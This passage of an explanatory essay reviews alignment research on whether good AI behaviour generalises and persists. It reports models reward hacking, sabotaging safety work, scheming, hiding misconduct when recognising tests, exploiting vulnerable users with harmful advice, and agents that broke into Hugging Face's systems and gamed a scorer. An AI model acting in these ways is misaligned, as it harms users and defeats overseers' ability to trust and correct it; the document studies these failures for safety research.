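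To separate the two, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured the same traits that the training had rewarded. The average gain over the other 13 was about 0.061, and most of those gains were smaller than that.

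It is also unclear how new the settings were. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests for deception and for cheating in code may both draw on the honesty that their training rewarded. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since a few general tendencies might influence conduct in many settings. Researchers can say exactly which proxy goal a new level rules out for an agent in a maze, but this is much harder for a model trained on 15 traits. A model that had learned to produce whatever a grader approves of could earn the training reward and do well on many of the evaluations.

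If a few general tendencies determined conduct, models that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on others. The researchers checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For each pair of evaluations, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.107. Shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03, so the relationship is stronger than chance would produce, but it is weak. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two models on one evaluation would also be the better on another only about 54% of the time.

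Even this agreement may come partly from general ability. When the researchers removed the effect of performance in science, mathematics and programming, average agreement fell to 0.063. Some groups of evaluations agreed much more closely, such as two tests of whether a model notices missing information, but two tests of cheating did not. The 33 evaluations included one for refusing harmful requests and several with no attacker, but the overall average does not show how closely those results were related.

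OpenAI also developed the models, wrote many of the evaluations and ran the tests. Its researchers had access that outsiders lack, including to prompts from real users, but an independent group has more reason to look for results that don't fit OpenAI's conclusions.

### Hostile personas and harmful retraining

The second part of the study tests what Jagadeesh and colleagues call persistence, or how well good behaviour survives attempts to undo it. They first placed a short description of a character before each conversation and told the model to act as that character. One harmful character gave misleading medical advice, and another gave mental health responses that OpenAI's rules disallow. A third character gave careful medical advice. The scores below are averages over five health and mental health evaluations.

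| Character | Baseline | Trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Misleading medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The model trained on the traits lost about half as much as the baseline under the first harmful character and much less under the second. It responded to the helpful character about as strongly as the baseline did, so it had not simply become worse at following instructions.

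These prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would try many prompts and keep the ones that worked. The experiment therefore shows resistance to two particular attempts at steering the model, not to the worst prompt someone could find. Jagadeesh and colleagues also call for tests with stronger attacks.

They also trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

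| Evaluation | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The new training made both models worse at medicine, as intended. In the model trained on the traits, the damage spread much less to other subjects. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, unlike the baseline in the other experiments. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make existing behaviour harder to change. The researchers accept this possibility and say they have not isolated the cause.

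In this study, one kind of training improved conduct in new settings and also made the model harder to steer towards harm. This supports the view that the two properties share a cause. It does not show that resistance to hostile prompts is evidence of good conduct elsewhere, because the researchers rewarded good conduct directly and resistance came with it. To test the other direction, researchers could train a model only to resist hostile prompts, then observe how it behaves on unfamiliar work.

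Persistence is also only as desirable as the behaviour that persists. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) suggest in *Misalignment or misuse?* that perfect robustness would prevent anyone from redirecting a system whose goals developers had chosen badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly worry about making undesirable characters permanent.

### Good behaviour that stays in the chat window

The results were less encouraging in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study Anthropic published in November 2025. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained models on text describing reward hacks, such as ways to make a program pass its tests without solving the problem, and then on tasks where these hacks earned reward. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including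 trying to sabotage safety work.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that misconduct disappeared from evaluations that looked like chats, but up to 70% of it remained on evaluations where the model worked as an agent. If a model had misbehaved in half of the agent cases before this training, it might still have done so in 35% of them afterward.

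Nobody was attacking the model in those agentic tasks. The safety training had the same gap as training on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the end. In a conversation, "behave well" and "behave well in conversations" call for the same responses, so training on conversations could not distinguish the two goals. The first stage of the experiment differed from CoinRun, however, because cheating earned more reward there.

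Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern on a smaller scale by training GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming were misaligned. But when the researchers added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

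Another experiment used recipes as training data. The fish recipes contained poison and the others were safe. A model trained on data with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on good conversations greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the instruction about Python, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none under the same instruction before any of this training.

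These results make it hard to separate the two properties strictly. Changing "road trip" to "fishing trip" is a very small edit that a search over small edits could in principle find, so the failure counts as a lack of input robustness as well as a failure to behave well in a new setting. A practical search would probably miss it, though, because the request is friendly and would not appear in a collection of hostile prompts. Dubiński and colleagues also doubt that a tester who had not seen the training data would guess the cue.

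MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions that accompany the bad behaviour in training. If the prompt permits cheating on a task, a model that cheats is acting within its instructions and has less reason to learn to misbehave in general. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misconduct by 75% to 90%. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning with reward hacking led to broad misalignment and that inoculation prompting prevented it. Training on synthetic documents intended to have the same effect did not prevent it.

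The prompt used for inoculation may itself become a cue for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the training prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, even though it had trained only on its own responses. The figure was 21.6% when it had trained on another model's responses. They used supervised training on a fixed set of examples, so the effect may be weaker in the reinforcement learning that Anthropic used.

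### Do jailbreak scores predict later misconduct?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. If resistance to jailbreaks reflected a general disposition to behave well, more resistant models should also misbehave less when they have an incentive to misbehave. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested a similar prediction on 11 open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

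They trained each model to please simulated users in three settings: a therapy chat, general advice and political questions. Half the users were cautious. The other half gave high ratings to responses that encouraged a harmful plan or echoed their politics. In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the language model replied, "Go for it!" The same language model steered a cautious user towards healthier ways to handle stress.

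Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated the easily exploited users, and compared this with its earlier score on a jailbreak benchmark. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations were −0.09, 0.07 and 0.21 in the three settings. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore barely predicted which models would exploit people. Several other safety benchmarks did little better. A benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, strongly predicted exploitation in general advice but not in the therapy chat.

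With only 11 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Training also rewarded harmful responses to some users, so the experiment measured how well good behaviour persists under a flawed reward, not whether the intended goal carries over after training with a correct one.

Safety training did help in the therapy chat, where two models without it became much more exploitative than safety-trained models of the same size. The protection was hard to see beforehand. Three models from one family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all began with no difference in how they treated the two groups of users. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model was exploiting the vulnerable group more than still smaller models did.

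### When a model can recognize the test

All of these evaluations assume that a model behaves during a test as it would in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from use.

This is a particular problem for research on scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined whether training against scheming carries over to new situations, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model may deliberately underperform or pursue other undesirable aims while seeming aligned. A fall in visible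 scheming could therefore mean that the model has stopped scheming, or that it has learned to recognize when someone is checking.

Jagadeesh and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their own models. Training on beneficial traits reduced misconduct from 68.0% to 39.4% on a test for scheming, and from 91.3% to 67.8% on one for deceptive use of tools, which the training had not specifically covered. In the separate comparison that left out refusals, the two models scored almost the same on scheming (0.549 and 0.551). The trained model therefore seems to have declined more of these tasks but been no more honest in the ones it carried out. On impossible coding tasks, misconduct barely changed, from 49.7% to 47.3%.

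They also checked whether the model was merely getting better at hiding misconduct. A second model read the first model's written reasoning and tried to identify where it had misbehaved. On all three tests, the second model detected misconduct at least as well as it did for the baseline. This result is reassuring as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

Sixteen of the study's 53 outside evaluations used prompts from real users, to reduce the chance that the model could recognize a test. The model trained on the traits did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 evaluations must have been about 11.5 points. The model may have behaved better where it could tell that it was being tested. Ordinary users' requests may also give a model fewer opportunities to misbehave, leaving less room for improvement. Jagadeesh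 and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out test recognition. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

### A failure without a hostile prompt

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

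The investigators do not attribute this to an outsider who altered the agents' inputs. Agents that read the message board did receive suggestions, but these came from other agents. Neither a certificate of robustness to small prompt edits nor a high score for refusing users' harmful requests would have been relevant to the incident.

The agents were clearly competent, and OpenAI did not want them to get a high score by cheating. This could be goal misgeneralization, but if cheating had sometimes earned reward in training, the reward would be at least partly at fault. That is a real possibility, because METR mentions earlier incidents during training. The agents may also have treated the break-in as part of the exercise, since the test involved finding and exploiting security flaws. In that case, they could have misjudged the limits of the task without having learned a general preference for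 high scores.

Investigators would need much more access to distinguish these explanations. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts and search the training data for comparable incidents. Training models without particular parts of that data would also help. If the cheating disappeared when developers removed tasks that had rewarded it, the reward would be the likely cause. If it persisted in models rewarded only for honest work, the case for a failure of goal generalization would be much stronger.
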